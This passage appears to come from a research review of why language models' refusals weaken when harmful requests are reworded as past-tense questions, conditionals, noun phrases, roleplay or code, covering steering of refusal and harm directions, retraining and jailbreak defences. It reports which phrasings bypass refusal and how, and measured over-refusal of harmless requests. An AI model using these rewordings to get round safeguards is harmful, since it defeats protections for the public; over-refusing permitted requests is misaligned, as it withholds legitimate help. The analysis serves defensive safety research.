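| Question, passive | 10 | 8 | 91 |
| Noun phrase | 21 | 13 | 83 |
| Conditional | 24 | 8 | 84 |

The past-tense effect comes partly from phrasing the request as a question. Changing a command into a present-tense question accounts for 11 of the 17 points in the past-tense row, and changing the tense to past adds the other six.

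The last column matters more for the question of comprehension. Gemma's accuracy hardly varied with the form of the request, though it should have been worse at telling harmful conditionals from harmless ones if it misread them. It made about as many mistakes on commands as on conditionals, but its mistakes on commands were all needless refusals, while most of those on conditionals were harmful answers. The form of the request seems to have changed the model's threshold for refusing while leaving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones roughly the same. These results come from one small model with one answer per request, so a difference of a few points means little.

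### From the refusal signal back to grammar

To find out what moves the threshold, Klerings and colleagues measured R, the strength of the signal along Gemma-2 2B's refusal direction at layer 15, and looked for features in earlier layers that would raise it.

The gradient of R answers this. It lists how fast R would change if each number in an earlier activation increased slightly. Nudging the activation by a small amount ε along a feature's direction d changes R by about

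ΔR ≈ ε (d · ∇R)

so the product d · ∇R scores each feature. With two-number activations, suppose raising the first number lifts R three times as fast as raising the second lowers it, which gives a gradient of (3, −1). A feature pointing along (0.8, 0.6) scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so amplifying it should push towards refusal. One pointing along (0, 1) scores −1 and should push the other way.

The method comes from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025). They tried it on the same model with three innocent prompts near the border of refusal, including one about how to hug a person. The top features for these prompts concerned harm. Amplifying a feature for sexual content made the model refuse the hugging request as sexually explicit, and amplifying one for infectious disease made it refuse a question about a laboratory experiment. Arditi later described the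 three prompts as "very cherry-picked" and said the method works for prompts close to the border.

Klerings and colleagues had a better supply of such prompts because they used all the harmful conditionals that the model answered, and they averaged the scores over them. They then kept only features that responded differently to commands and conditionals in separate collections of text. Among the features more active on commands, they took the 50 highest-scoring in each of the first five layers and chose candidates whose labels mentioned grammar or phrasing. Because this search filtered on grammar from the start, it can show that grammatical features affect refusal, but not that they matter more than features for harm.

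The feature they studied most closely is in layer 5, and its label mentions imperative verbs and commands. They added it to every token of the request at 1.5 times its highest normal activation. Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven reworded forms, and it refused all 97 when they amplified the feature. Adding random features instead produced refusals about 18% of the time.

That comparison somewhat favors the imperative feature, because the researchers selected it for raising the refusal signal and tuned its strength to raise the signal as far as possible. The random features got the same strengths with no selection or tuning. A tougher control would be a feature with an equally high score that concerns neither grammar nor harm. Still, the result did not depend on a single feature. Of the nine candidates that passed the tests, seven turned over 90% of the answers into refusals.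 Similar features did so for 97% of answers in Qwen 2.5 7B and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Amplifying the feature also made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests it had been answering, depending on their form. Suppressing it had much less effect. Gemma had refused all of the harmful commands, and when the researchers suppressed the feature, Gemma gave harmless answers to 23% of them and harmful answers to only 8%.

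Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate", which needs both a harmful meaning and the form of a command, though a strong enough signal of one kind can partly make up for the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a request scores points for harm and for sounding like a command, and the model refuses at 10. A request with 8 points for harm reaches 12 as a command, which adds 4, but stays at 8 as a conditional, which adds nothing. The model refuses a more harmful request, at 11, in any form. If the command signal is then amplified so that it adds 6, the harmful conditional rises to 14 and a harmless request on a touchy subject rises from 5 to 11, so the model refuses both. A request for a bread recipe, which scores 0 for harm, reaches only 6.

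Consistent with this account, three models refused 60 harmless everyday commands between 0 and 1% of the time, so phrasing a request as a command does not trigger refusal by itself.

But the invented numbers describe a sum with a cut-off, and nothing in the experiments favours an AND-gate over a sum. A strict AND-gate would stop refusing once the command signal was gone, but Gemma mostly kept refusing. The paper nevertheless concludes that syntax is a necessary condition for refusal. This contradicts its own data, in which form contributes to the decision but isn't required, since Gemma refused 98 of the 100 harmful statements and roughly three quarters of the harmful conditionals.

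Research on tense also supports this view. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) compared the pathways active in four models when a past-tense request succeeded with those active when it failed. They found a small set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that appeared only in the successes. In Llama 3.1 8B, some of these heads carried enough information to distinguish past from present tense with up to 77% accuracy. Switching the heads off lowered the success rate of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 percentage points, from starting rates of 28 to 51%, while switching off random heads lowered it by one or two points. Most of the effect remained, so these heads are only one of several causes. Park and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the harm but fail to start a refusal. However, they tested the heads for tense, and relied largely on earlier work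 for the claim that recognising harm is separate from refusing.

### Retraining with varied refusals

If training explains why models refuse commands most reliably, commands should be common in the training data. Klerings and colleagues checked the last sentence of each user prompt in the training data for three open model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Of these sentences, 59 to 87% were commands, depending on the model family and training stage, and 96 to 97% were in the active voice.

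This support is weaker than it first appears. In the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 training data, the safety examples were more evenly split between commands and questions than the rest. A model that learns what predicts refusal would therefore associate commands mostly with ordinary helpful answers, which should, if anything, make it slightly less likely to refuse them. Klerings and colleagues argue that the imbalance in the data as a whole outweighs the balance in the safety examples, but counting sentences can't establish that, so they had to train models to test it.

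They took the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no refusal training to undo, and fine-tuned it on a tenth of the Tulu-3 data. Safety examples made up 1% of the mix. One model saw them as commands only, and another saw them rewritten in varied forms. A third saw none. These are the success rates at ten tries, in percent:

| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
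|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Question, present | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive | 76 | 49 | 13 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |

Refusals learned from commands carried over well to statements, partly to questions and hardly at all to conditionals. When the training examples were varied, the success rate of attacks phrased as conditionals fell from 85% to 8%.

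This result is the strongest evidence against misreading in this line of work. The models in the last two columns started from the same base model and saw the same ordinary instructions, so they differed only in the wording of their safety examples. If the first model answered conditionals because it didn't understand them, then differently worded refusals, at most 1% of the training data, must have taught the second to understand them. That is hard to believe, and general ability shows no sign of it. On WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two nouns a sentence refers to, the first model scored 77.6 and the second 78.0. On a broad test of knowledge, they scored 63.7 and 62.9. The model trained on commands also gave answers to conditionals that a judge found harmful, so it had evidently understood most of those requests.

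The experiment doesn't rule out that the original model failed to detect harm in conditionals, since training on varied examples might have taught it to do so. Klerings and colleagues report harm probe results for the original models, where accuracy was similar for all grammatical forms, but not for the retrained ones.

The first column is also evidence against the idea that safety examples cause the whole problem. Without any safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to 38% of commands and 90% of conditionals. Something else had already made it more likely to answer conditionals, perhaps stray refusals in the ordinary data or patterns learned in pretraining. Training on commands then widened the gap from 52 points to 85.

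Refusal still depended on form after training on the varied examples. After retraining, the worst case was commands, at 23%. The paper's introduction describes the worst case as falling from 85% to 8%, but those figures are for conditionals. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the ordinary data, still mostly commands, pushed the model towards obeying them, while the training data had fewer refused requests phrased as commands than before. A worse possibility is that the model learned a new shortcut, refusing requests in unusual forms on sensitive subjects with little regard to how harmful they were. This could work well in training because conditionals and noun phrases would be rare in the ordinary data and common among the refusals.

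Testing the retrained models on harmless requests in the same eight forms would show whether that happened, but the published results include no such test. Park and colleagues showed this risk when they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on a mix with 30% past-tense refusals. The success rate of harmful past-tense requests fell from 51% to zero, while refusals of harmless but tricky requests rose from 13% to 98.5%. Such an extreme result is unlikely with a 1% share of safety data. Still, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how models come to refuse harmless phrases, including ordinary ways of asking for help, because those phrases appeared in harmful training requests. These refusals became rarer as the researchers reworded the phrases to look less like the training data.

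The same language model wrote the varied training examples and the test requests, following the same instructions. The 8% was therefore measured on forms and a style that were familiar to the retrained model from its training. It is not known whether the improvement would extend to a ninth form.

Two defences that weren't designed to address grammar did less. One trains a model to recover and refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, and it narrowed the worst-case gap in Gemma-2 9B only from 25 to 19 points. The other, circuit breakers, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model starts to represent harmful content. It worked as intended on harmful commands, but harmful requests in other forms mostly led to an ordinary refusal. Klerings and colleagues think models may process the forms along different internal pathways. That would fit poorly with a purely shallow explanation, under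 which the harm signal should be much the same in every form. However, the difference may simply arise because the circuit breakers were themselves trained on commands.

### Does the form tell the model something about intent?

Someone who asks how people used to do something may be a historian, while someone who demands instructions probably wants to use them. If mood and tense help indicate what a person intends, then a model that responds to them is exercising judgement, and it would be unfair to call its refusals shallow.

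Some of the evidence fits this objection. In all eight of the main models that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested, questions about the future succeeded less often than questions about the past. The gap was widest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where future-tense questions succeeded 5% of the time and past-tense questions 53%. They suggest that models may treat questions about the past as history and questions about the future as plans. OpenAI's o1 models reason before answering, and summaries of that reasoning often showed a model recognising that a past-tense request might be harmful, then going ahead because it was a historical reference. A model that had misread the request could hardly have made that judgement about intent.

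Intent explains the gap between past-tense and future-tense requests better than the gap between either one and a direct request. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 61% of the requests when they were phrased in the future tense and 1% when they were direct. A person who asks how something will be done is surely no more innocent than one who asks for it to be done now. Intent also doesn't easily explain the results for noun phrases, since rewording "Explain how to bake bread" as a request about "the baking of bread" hardly changes what the speaker wants. Gemma-2 2B answered more harmful requests when they were phrased as noun phrases than when they were past-tense questions.

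An innocent motive also wouldn't justify every answer. The judges in these studies were looking for harmful content in the answers, and a model can say when and why people did something without giving working instructions. The o1 models seem to have partly done this, as many of their answers were more general and less useful to an attacker.

The training experiments are even harder to explain by intent, because changing the refusal examples changed how well models refused commands. Bianchi and colleagues found more harmful answers to commands from models that had learned refusal from questions. In the retraining by Klerings and colleagues, commands went from the best-defended form to the worst when the refusal examples became more varied. If models refused commands most because commands reveal the most intent, commands should have stayed the best-defended form, since what people mean by a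 command didn't change between the runs.

So intent probably explains some of the extra leniency towards the past tense, and perhaps a good deal of it in a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it doesn't explain why the order of the forms depends on the training data.

### Is it grammar, or the sense of being asked?

The imperative feature might detect requests rather than grammatical form. Such a feature would be active on most commands, since most commands ask for something. It would also be active on "I would like a bread recipe", which makes a request but is grammatically a statement.

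The labels tend to support this reading. In Llama, the corresponding feature responds to phrases about getting guidance or instructions, and in Qwen the label is "instructions". Two of the successful features in Gemma respond to "how to", which occurs in questions and noun phrases as easily as in commands. The comparison used to pick out grammatical features was also rough. The commands came from sitcom dialogue and Wikipedia deletion debates, and the conditionals came from a different collection of English, so a feature could pass by responding to people telling each other what to do.

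Gemma's behaviour also indicates that refusal doesn't depend on the imperative verb. It refused 98% of harmful statements, whereas it should have refused them about as rarely as questions if the verb were what mattered. Klerings and colleagues suggest that statements and commands may both express harmful intent more openly. On that view, conditionals are refused least often because they are least like requests. They ask what would happen without stating a wish for help.

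This makes little difference to the misreading explanation, since a model that is sensitive to how directly someone asks has read the sentence well enough to tell. It matters more to whether "shallow" is the right word. Directness is part of what a request means, and it can be a fair clue to what the person wants. But a refusal that lapses when the wording becomes less direct still depends on something other than the harm in the request.

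The steering result is also consistent with the model missing the harm in complex sentences. When Lee and colleagues amplified a feature for sexual content, the model treated an innocent request as if it were sexual. If the imperative feature represents a sense of being ordered to do something, amplifying it might likewise make a harmful request look more harmful to the model, and the stronger harm signal would then cause the refusal. Either of two tests would settle this, but Klerings and colleagues report neither. One is to measure the harm signal while steering the imperative feature. The other is to check whether the feature responds to imperatives that ask for nothing, such as "Have a nice weekend", and not to requests without an imperative.

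### Unusual forms and complex sentences

Most of these forms are unusual but no more complex than a command. Klerings and colleagues left out embedded clauses because these mostly add context around an unchanged main clause.

The conditional is the exception, and its added clause may have helped make it the worst form. But in Gemma-2 2B, noun phrases drew 21 harmful answers, close to the conditional's 24. A conditional is also more hypothetical and less direct than the other forms, which could also explain its result. After retraining, conditionals were among the best-defended forms at 8%, which suggests that any effect of complexity is small or at least easy to train away.

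Mismatched generalisation gives a reason to expect complex sentences to behave the same way. Safety examples are probably short and plain, so a request with several nested clauses would be unfamiliar, just as a noun phrase is. The effect may not be specific to grammar. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) studies how training on superficial styles, such as answers laid out as lists, makes models more vulnerable.

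Extending the results on mood and tense to complex sentences is still an extrapolation, and the JADE rewrites can't confirm it because they changed more than structure. A cleaner experiment would keep every request a command, add harmless relative clauses one at a time, and ask comprehension questions at each step. If the model stopped refusing but still answered those questions correctly, unfamiliar structure would be enough to cause the failure, just as unfamiliar mood is. If it kept refusing until comprehension began to fail, misreading would again be the better explanation for complex sentences, and the results on mood and tense would have little bearing on them.

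## The case that the model reads the request but misses the harm

A person can understand every word of "Which vase suits lilies on the windowsill where the cat sleeps?" without noticing the danger. Lilies are poisonous to cats, but the question doesn't mention poison, and someone choosing a vase may not think of it. The same person might answer correctly if asked directly whether lilies harm cats.

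Rewording could have a similar effect on a language model. The model would parse the request correctly and have the knowledge needed to recognize the harm, but the new wording would not activate that knowledge before the answer begins. This explains on-topic answers better than misreading does, and it is compatible with the retraining results of Klerings and colleagues.

Refusal rates can't distinguish missed harm from shallow refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests in encoded text, says the two need opposite remedies. If the harm signal is intact but unused, developers should repair the link between the signal and refusal. If the signal itself is degraded, they need more or better safety data. The researchers used a probe to try to tell which was the case, but they counted the attempt as a defect of their study and reported only behaviour.

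### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues first found that removing the formatting tokens after a request made models refuse far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that refusal often forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the full prompt.

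They used plain instructions, without jailbreak techniques, and sorted them by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. The model's mistakes were the informative cases. A harmful request that the model accepted should lie near the refused harmful ones if the activations at a position track harm, and near the accepted harmless ones if they track the decision.

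At the last token of the request, the model's mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model accepted had representations closer to those of other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused had representations closer to those of other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, both kinds of mistake grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but none of them grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

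Zhao and colleagues raise another possible reading of the result for the later position. The activations there might still represent harm, but incorrectly. An accepted harmful request would then lie among the harmless ones because the model had missed the harm and classified the request as harmless. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### A question that separates the two signals

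The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last token of the request. Adding it to harmless requests made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 models refuse them, as adding the refusal direction does. In Llama2 the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But two nearly unrelated directions could still have the same effect, so distinguishing them required a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different responses.

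They created one by adding a question to each request, a test they call reply inversion. The question asks whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for an agreeable word, while "No" is the kind of word that starts a refusal. These are the typical answers that Zhao and colleagues give:

| Request | No steering | Harm signal reversed | Refusal direction added |
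|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No | No |

In the third column, the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the harmless request and subtracted it from the harmful one. The answer flipped both times. Adding the direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" here, and a direction that only produced refusal words could not do both. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of harm.

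The last column is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the refusal direction did not change the model's judgement. But "No" is both the correct answer and a refusal-like word, so the model would have said it either way. The harmful request is more informative, because the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction probably just made the word "No" more likely, since taken literally, the new answer would mean that the model now considered the request harmless.

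A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that answering "No" is not a real refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that this kind of refusal is shallow, in that the direction directly brings out words that mean refusal in the context. They also expected that without the fixed choice of answers, results would be mixed, and the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline.

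### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

When Zhao and colleagues took the same measurements on jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of the prompts. In those cases the model had detected the harm and answered anyway. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests similarly removed the refusals but barely changed the harm signal.

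They also built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by which cluster its activations fall in. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The other quarter of these prompts looked harmless by Qwen2's own internal signal, so missed harm could explain why they worked. Persuasion prompts are written in ordinary language, so they resemble reworded requests more than strings of gibberish do.

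The evidence on persona jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character, suggests that the model does detect the harm. *HARC* measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and found that successful persona prompts kept the harm signal high but suppressed the refusal signal.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested this with better controls. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, and placed both in the same roleplay prompt. The average difference between the harmful and harmless activations should then mostly reflect harm. They compared this difference with and without the roleplay:

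ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the difference for the plain requests and δ is the difference for the same requests inside the roleplay. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A ρ of 1 means the roleplay left the contrast at full strength along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. Suppose r is (3, 4) both at the request and at the tokens that introduce the reply. If δ is (3, 3) at the request, ρ is 21/25, or 0.84. If δ is (1, 0.5) where the reply begins, ρ is 5/25, or 0.2.

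These numbers are invented, but Chowdhury and colleagues found the same pattern across three model families. The contrast stayed strong over the tokens of the request and shrank where the reply begins. Where they could compare the two outcomes, it shrank more when the roleplay overcame the refusal than when the model still refused. When they reversed some of the internal changes the roleplay had caused, the models refused again.

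This rules out missed harm as the explanation for most successful roleplay attacks of this kind, but it is weak evidence about rewording. A roleplay prompt keeps the harmful request word for word, so the request's tokens would be expected to still carry the signal. Attacks that change the request itself are a better test of whether the model misses the harm.

### Rewriting the request and hiding it in code

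The main evidence that the model misses the harm comes from two other attacks that *HARC* examines. One uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it succeeds, and the other disguises the request as a programming task. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B at a late layer.

| Prompt | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal just before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
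|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewritten request | Below the level of harmless requests | Present | High |
| Request disguised as code | About the level of harmless requests | About the level of harmless requests | Moderate |

For the last column, the researchers averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They computed a new harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, because they could not use the direction from the request. The original models refused to write harmful answers, so the researchers obtained those answers by ablating the refusal direction.

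The harm signal therefore came back after the model started writing, even when it had been missing from the rewritten request. This fits the idea that the model understood the request but missed the harm at first, much as someone might remember that lilies are poisonous to cats only while writing "put the vase next to the cat". The researchers think the recognition comes too late because the model is already committed to answering.

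However, an answer usually states openly what the rewritten request only implied, so harm is easier to detect in the answer. The return of the signal shows that the model can recognise this kind of harm in plain text, but not that it missed the harm in the request. That claim depends on the low reading in the second column, which there are several reasons to doubt.

The rewritten requests scored lower than harmless ones. If the model had merely missed the harm, they should have scored about the same. The effect was also among its strongest in the first few layers, where the model has had little chance to combine the words into a meaning. *HARC* suggests that the rewritten requests "syntactically resemble safety-aligned or educational content". If so, the score may reflect style as well as harm, because the harmful and harmless requests used to find the direction came from different datasets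 and weren't matched for form.

The paper's general account is that jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal, yet in Llama the signal was present for rewritten requests that the model went on to answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper describes rewritten requests in one place as moderate to high on both the harm and refusal signals, and in another as having a negative harm signal. The harm signal may well be weaker in rewritten requests, but these results don't establish that this is why the model answers them.

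The code attack is a clearer example of missing harm, since its prompts looked harmless on both signals in both models. Failure to understand the code doesn't seem to be the reason, because the attack worked better on larger models, which should be better at working out what the code asks for. Its harmfulness score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.35 to 0.69 between Llama's 8B and 70B versions and from 0.42 to 0.63 between Qwen's 7B and 72B versions. The researchers say this better understanding makes larger models easier to jailbreak in general, but the other three attacks they tested on Qwen all became less effective at the larger size.

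### Does a weaker harm signal make a jailbreak succeed?

If jailbreaks work because the model misses the harm, those that weaken the harm signal most should tend to succeed most often. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) had already looked for this relation in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four chat models. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one, keeping most of its words and sentence structure, so the direction is less likely to include differences of form than the one in *HARC*.

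In most of the models, successful jailbreaks had a weaker harm signal at the end of the prompt than plain requests, but the size of the drop did not predict success. Two of the largest drops came from jailbreaks that mix the harmful question with harmless writing tasks. One of these, which asks for poems, succeeded only 33% of the time in Vicuna 13B, where the most successful persona prompt reached 97%. In Qwen1.5 14B, another persona prompt also succeeded 97% of the time, though its harm signal dropped fairly little.

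The large drops may be due to how the prompts end. In both of the jailbreaks that mix tasks, the printed example ends with a harmless task, such as a recipe for cookies. A measurement taken at the end of such a prompt would probably show less harm even if the model had detected the harmful question in the middle.

The harm signal that Ball and colleagues saw fall may also have been partly a refusal signal, because they measured it at a tag marking the end of the instruction. That tag is one of the formatting tokens where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by refusal. Ball and colleagues were aware of this risk and repeated the analysis using an average over all the prompt's tokens. The harm signal still fell, but by less in every model except MPT 7B.

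Ball and colleagues described the 2024 evidence as correlational and added an intervention for the version published in 2026. They computed the average change that each type of jailbreak makes to the activations, then subtracted this change from prompts that had succeeded with the same or another type of jailbreak. In Vicuna 13B, only 2% of the prompts still worked. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the change before subtracting it, 48% still worked. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left 66% working.

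In Vicuna 13B, most of the benefit of undoing a jailbreak came from restoring whatever lies along the harmfulness direction. Results were similar in Llama 2 13B, where the share of prompts that still worked rose from 0 to 58% once the researchers removed that direction. In MPT 7B, removing it had little effect, and the share rose only from 5% to 7%. The researchers conclude that suppressing perceived harm is a central mechanism in most of the models but not the only one. That is probably too strong as a claim about harm alone, because their direction may include some refusal.

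### Training both signals at once

If models answer because the harm signal is weak or disconnected from refusal, strengthening both signals should help. The *HARC* researchers fine-tuned models to do this. They measured the harm signal at the last token of the request and the refusal signal at the formatting tokens after it, each as a cosine similarity between the activation and the relevant direction. For a harmful request, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

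L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the two similarities and m is a target of 0.5. A persona prompt with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, all of it from the refusal term. A request whose harm the model has missed, with signals of 0 and 0.1, would have a loss of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. For harmless requests, the loss penalises either signal for being above zero. The researchers applied the same formulas to the first 32 tokens of the answer. They also trained the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and added a penalty for changing its answers to harmless ones.

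Averaged over four kinds of attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen-2.5-7B, a factor of about 4.7 in each. The paper calls this score attack success rate, but it is the average of a judge's 1 to 5 ratings of the answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.09 could therefore mean that the model complied fully with 9% of the requests, or that it gave slightly inappropriate answers to many more.

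The researchers also trained versions of the model with parts of the loss left out. These are the results for Llama. The last column is the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Training | Rewritten requests | Persuasion | Code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| Refusals only | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
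| Refusals, with harmless answers preserved | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 6.5% |
| The same, plus both signals in the request | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.270 | 3.9% |
| The same, plus both signals in the answer | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.220 | 7.8% |
| All of these | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5% |

Ordinary refusal training, which has no term for the harm signal, handled rewritten and persuasive requests about as well as the full method did. Its main drawback was that the model refused more than twice as many harmless requests as before. The extra terms made refusal more accurate, but they weren't needed to stop the attacks.

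The fifth row bears most directly on missed harm. The version in that row had no term for raising the harm signal in the request, yet it scored about as well overall as the version that did. If failure to recognise harm in the request were the main weakness, training on the request should have mattered more. It did matter more in Qwen, where the average over the same three attacks was 0.147 with training on the request and 0.217 with training on the answer. The results are mixed, and the training could also have changed the harm signal in the request indirectly.

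The success of the full method does not show that the models had recognised the harm all along and needed only a better link to refusal, though the researchers suggest something like this when they describe the method as strengthening an existing signal. The loss raises the harm and refusal signals separately and has no term linking them, so it could repair missing recognition just as well as a missing link. After training, the rewritten requests in Llama moved towards the plain harmful ones on both signals, although the researchers had checked that none of the test prompts appeared in the training data. The model must already have been extracting enough of the requests' content for the training to carry over, which is further evidence against misreading.

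Code attacks improved least. The *HARC* researchers explain this by saying that the training signal is tiny when an activation is at right angles to the harm and refusal directions, as it is for code attacks. The formula implies the opposite. The gradient of a cosine similarity p with respect to an activation h has length

√(1 − p²) / |h|

and this is largest when p is zero, so activations at right angles to the direction should get the strongest push. A likelier reason is that the model learned from ordinary harmful requests, and what it learned did not extend to code. That would be another case of mismatched generalisation, this time in recognising harm as well as in refusing.

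### How much of this applies to complex sentences?

None of these researchers varied syntactic complexity alone. Personas add text around a request, code replaces ordinary grammar, and rewriting can change a request's vocabulary and apparent purpose along with its structure. Any of these changes could lower the harm signal for a rewritten request.

The lily example suggests that vocabulary and purpose matter more than structure. The danger is easy to miss because no word in the question refers to it. Adding clauses would not hide it further. "Which vase suits the poisonous lilies that Anna bought for the windowsill where the cat sleeps?" has a more complex structure, but the danger is obvious. If the model can parse a complex sentence that keeps the alarming words and the relations between them, it has the same evidence of harm as it would from a simple one. Missed harm therefore explains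 requests that are euphemistic or conceal their purpose better than it explains those that are merely complex. Rewrites like JADE's, which also changed some of the words, could involve both.

The available evidence is against the idea that changing a request's grammatical form makes the model miss the harm. Klerings and colleagues found that a harm probe was about equally accurate on all eight forms they tested, although what such probes detect is open to dispute. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the harmful requests that models accepted were plain instructions with no persona or disguise. The activations for these requests still grouped with those for other harmful requests, so at least some ordinary failures to refuse happen after the model has detected the harm.

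The pattern may also differ from one model to the next. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to small models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. The success rates of jailbreak prompts correlated at 0.81 between these models, compared with 0.98 between two safety-trained copies of one pretrained model. The same attack template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs with different seeds. The studies of harm signals each used one released version of every model, so a finding such as "rewriting suppresses harm in Llama" may be partly due to chance in a single training run.

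Structure alone might cause a model to miss harm, because the model has to combine the meaning of the whole request by the time it starts to answer, and a long sentence can end far from its harmful part. In "Put the lilies by the cat that sleeps on the windowsill that Anna painted", the last words are about painting. A weak harm signal at "painted" could mean that the danger had dropped out of the model's summary of the request, or that the signal was still strong at "cat" and the researchers had measured it in the wrong place. Averaging the signal over all the tokens of the request, as Chowdhury and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations. So would reordering the clauses so that the sentence ends with the cat. If that brought back the refusal while the model answered comprehension questions equally well in both versions, the problem would be the position of the harm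 in the sentence rather than the number of clauses.

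## What language models represent about sentence structure, and what they use

Comprehension questions test only indirectly whether a model has parsed a sentence. A model can answer correctly by guessing from the vocabulary, or answer incorrectly even though it parsed the sentence correctly. Researchers have therefore looked for parse trees in models' activations. They have found a good deal of structure there, but it is much less clear what models do with it.

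### Finding a parse tree in the activations

The best-known method is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They tried it on ELMo and BERT, two early language models trained on plain text, without parse trees.

The probe is a single matrix, B, that transforms the activations of every word. After the transformation, the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the parse tree. The squared distance is

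d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations of the two words. In other words, subtract one list from the other, apply B, square each number in the result and add up the squares. Training adjusts B to make the total error as small as possible:

Σ (1/|s|²) Σ |T(i, j) − d(i, j)²|

Here T(i, j) is the number of links between words i and j in the tree, and |s| is the length of the sentence. The outer sum runs over sentences and the inner one over pairs of words.

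In "Anna fed hungry cats yesterday", the root is "fed". "Anna", "cats" and "yesterday" attach to it, and "hungry" attaches to "cats". Ordinary distances can't reproduce this tree. "Anna" and "cats" are two links apart with "fed" halfway between them, so the three words would have to lie on a straight line. So would "Anna", "fed" and "yesterday". "Cats" and "yesterday" would then be at the same point, but they should be two links apart.

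Google's PAIR research team showed that squared distances avoid this problem for any tree. In their construction, every link has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each word's position is the sum of the links on its path from the root. In the table, the four numbers stand for the links fed–Anna, fed–cats, fed–yesterday and cats–hungry.

| Word | Position | Squared distance from "hungry" | Links from "hungry" in the tree |
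|---|---|---|---|
| fed | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| cats | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| yesterday | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| hungry | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

For "Anna" and "hungry", the difference is (1, −1, 0, −1), and the squares add up to 3. "Fed" and "hungry" are neighbours in the sentence, but the distance between them here is 2, as in the tree. Real activations also encode word meanings and much else. If a fifth number recorded whether a word names a living thing, it would distort these distances, and B would have to remove it.

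To build a tree, Hewitt and Manning connected all the words using the links with the smallest total distance. In the example, those are the four pairs at distance 1, which are the true links. On newspaper sentences, the method recovered 82.5% of the true links from the best layer of BERT-large. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9%, and two of the four in the sentence about Anna. A version of ELMo with random weights in place of its trained context layer reached 59.8%, so the networks had learned much of the structure that the method recovered.

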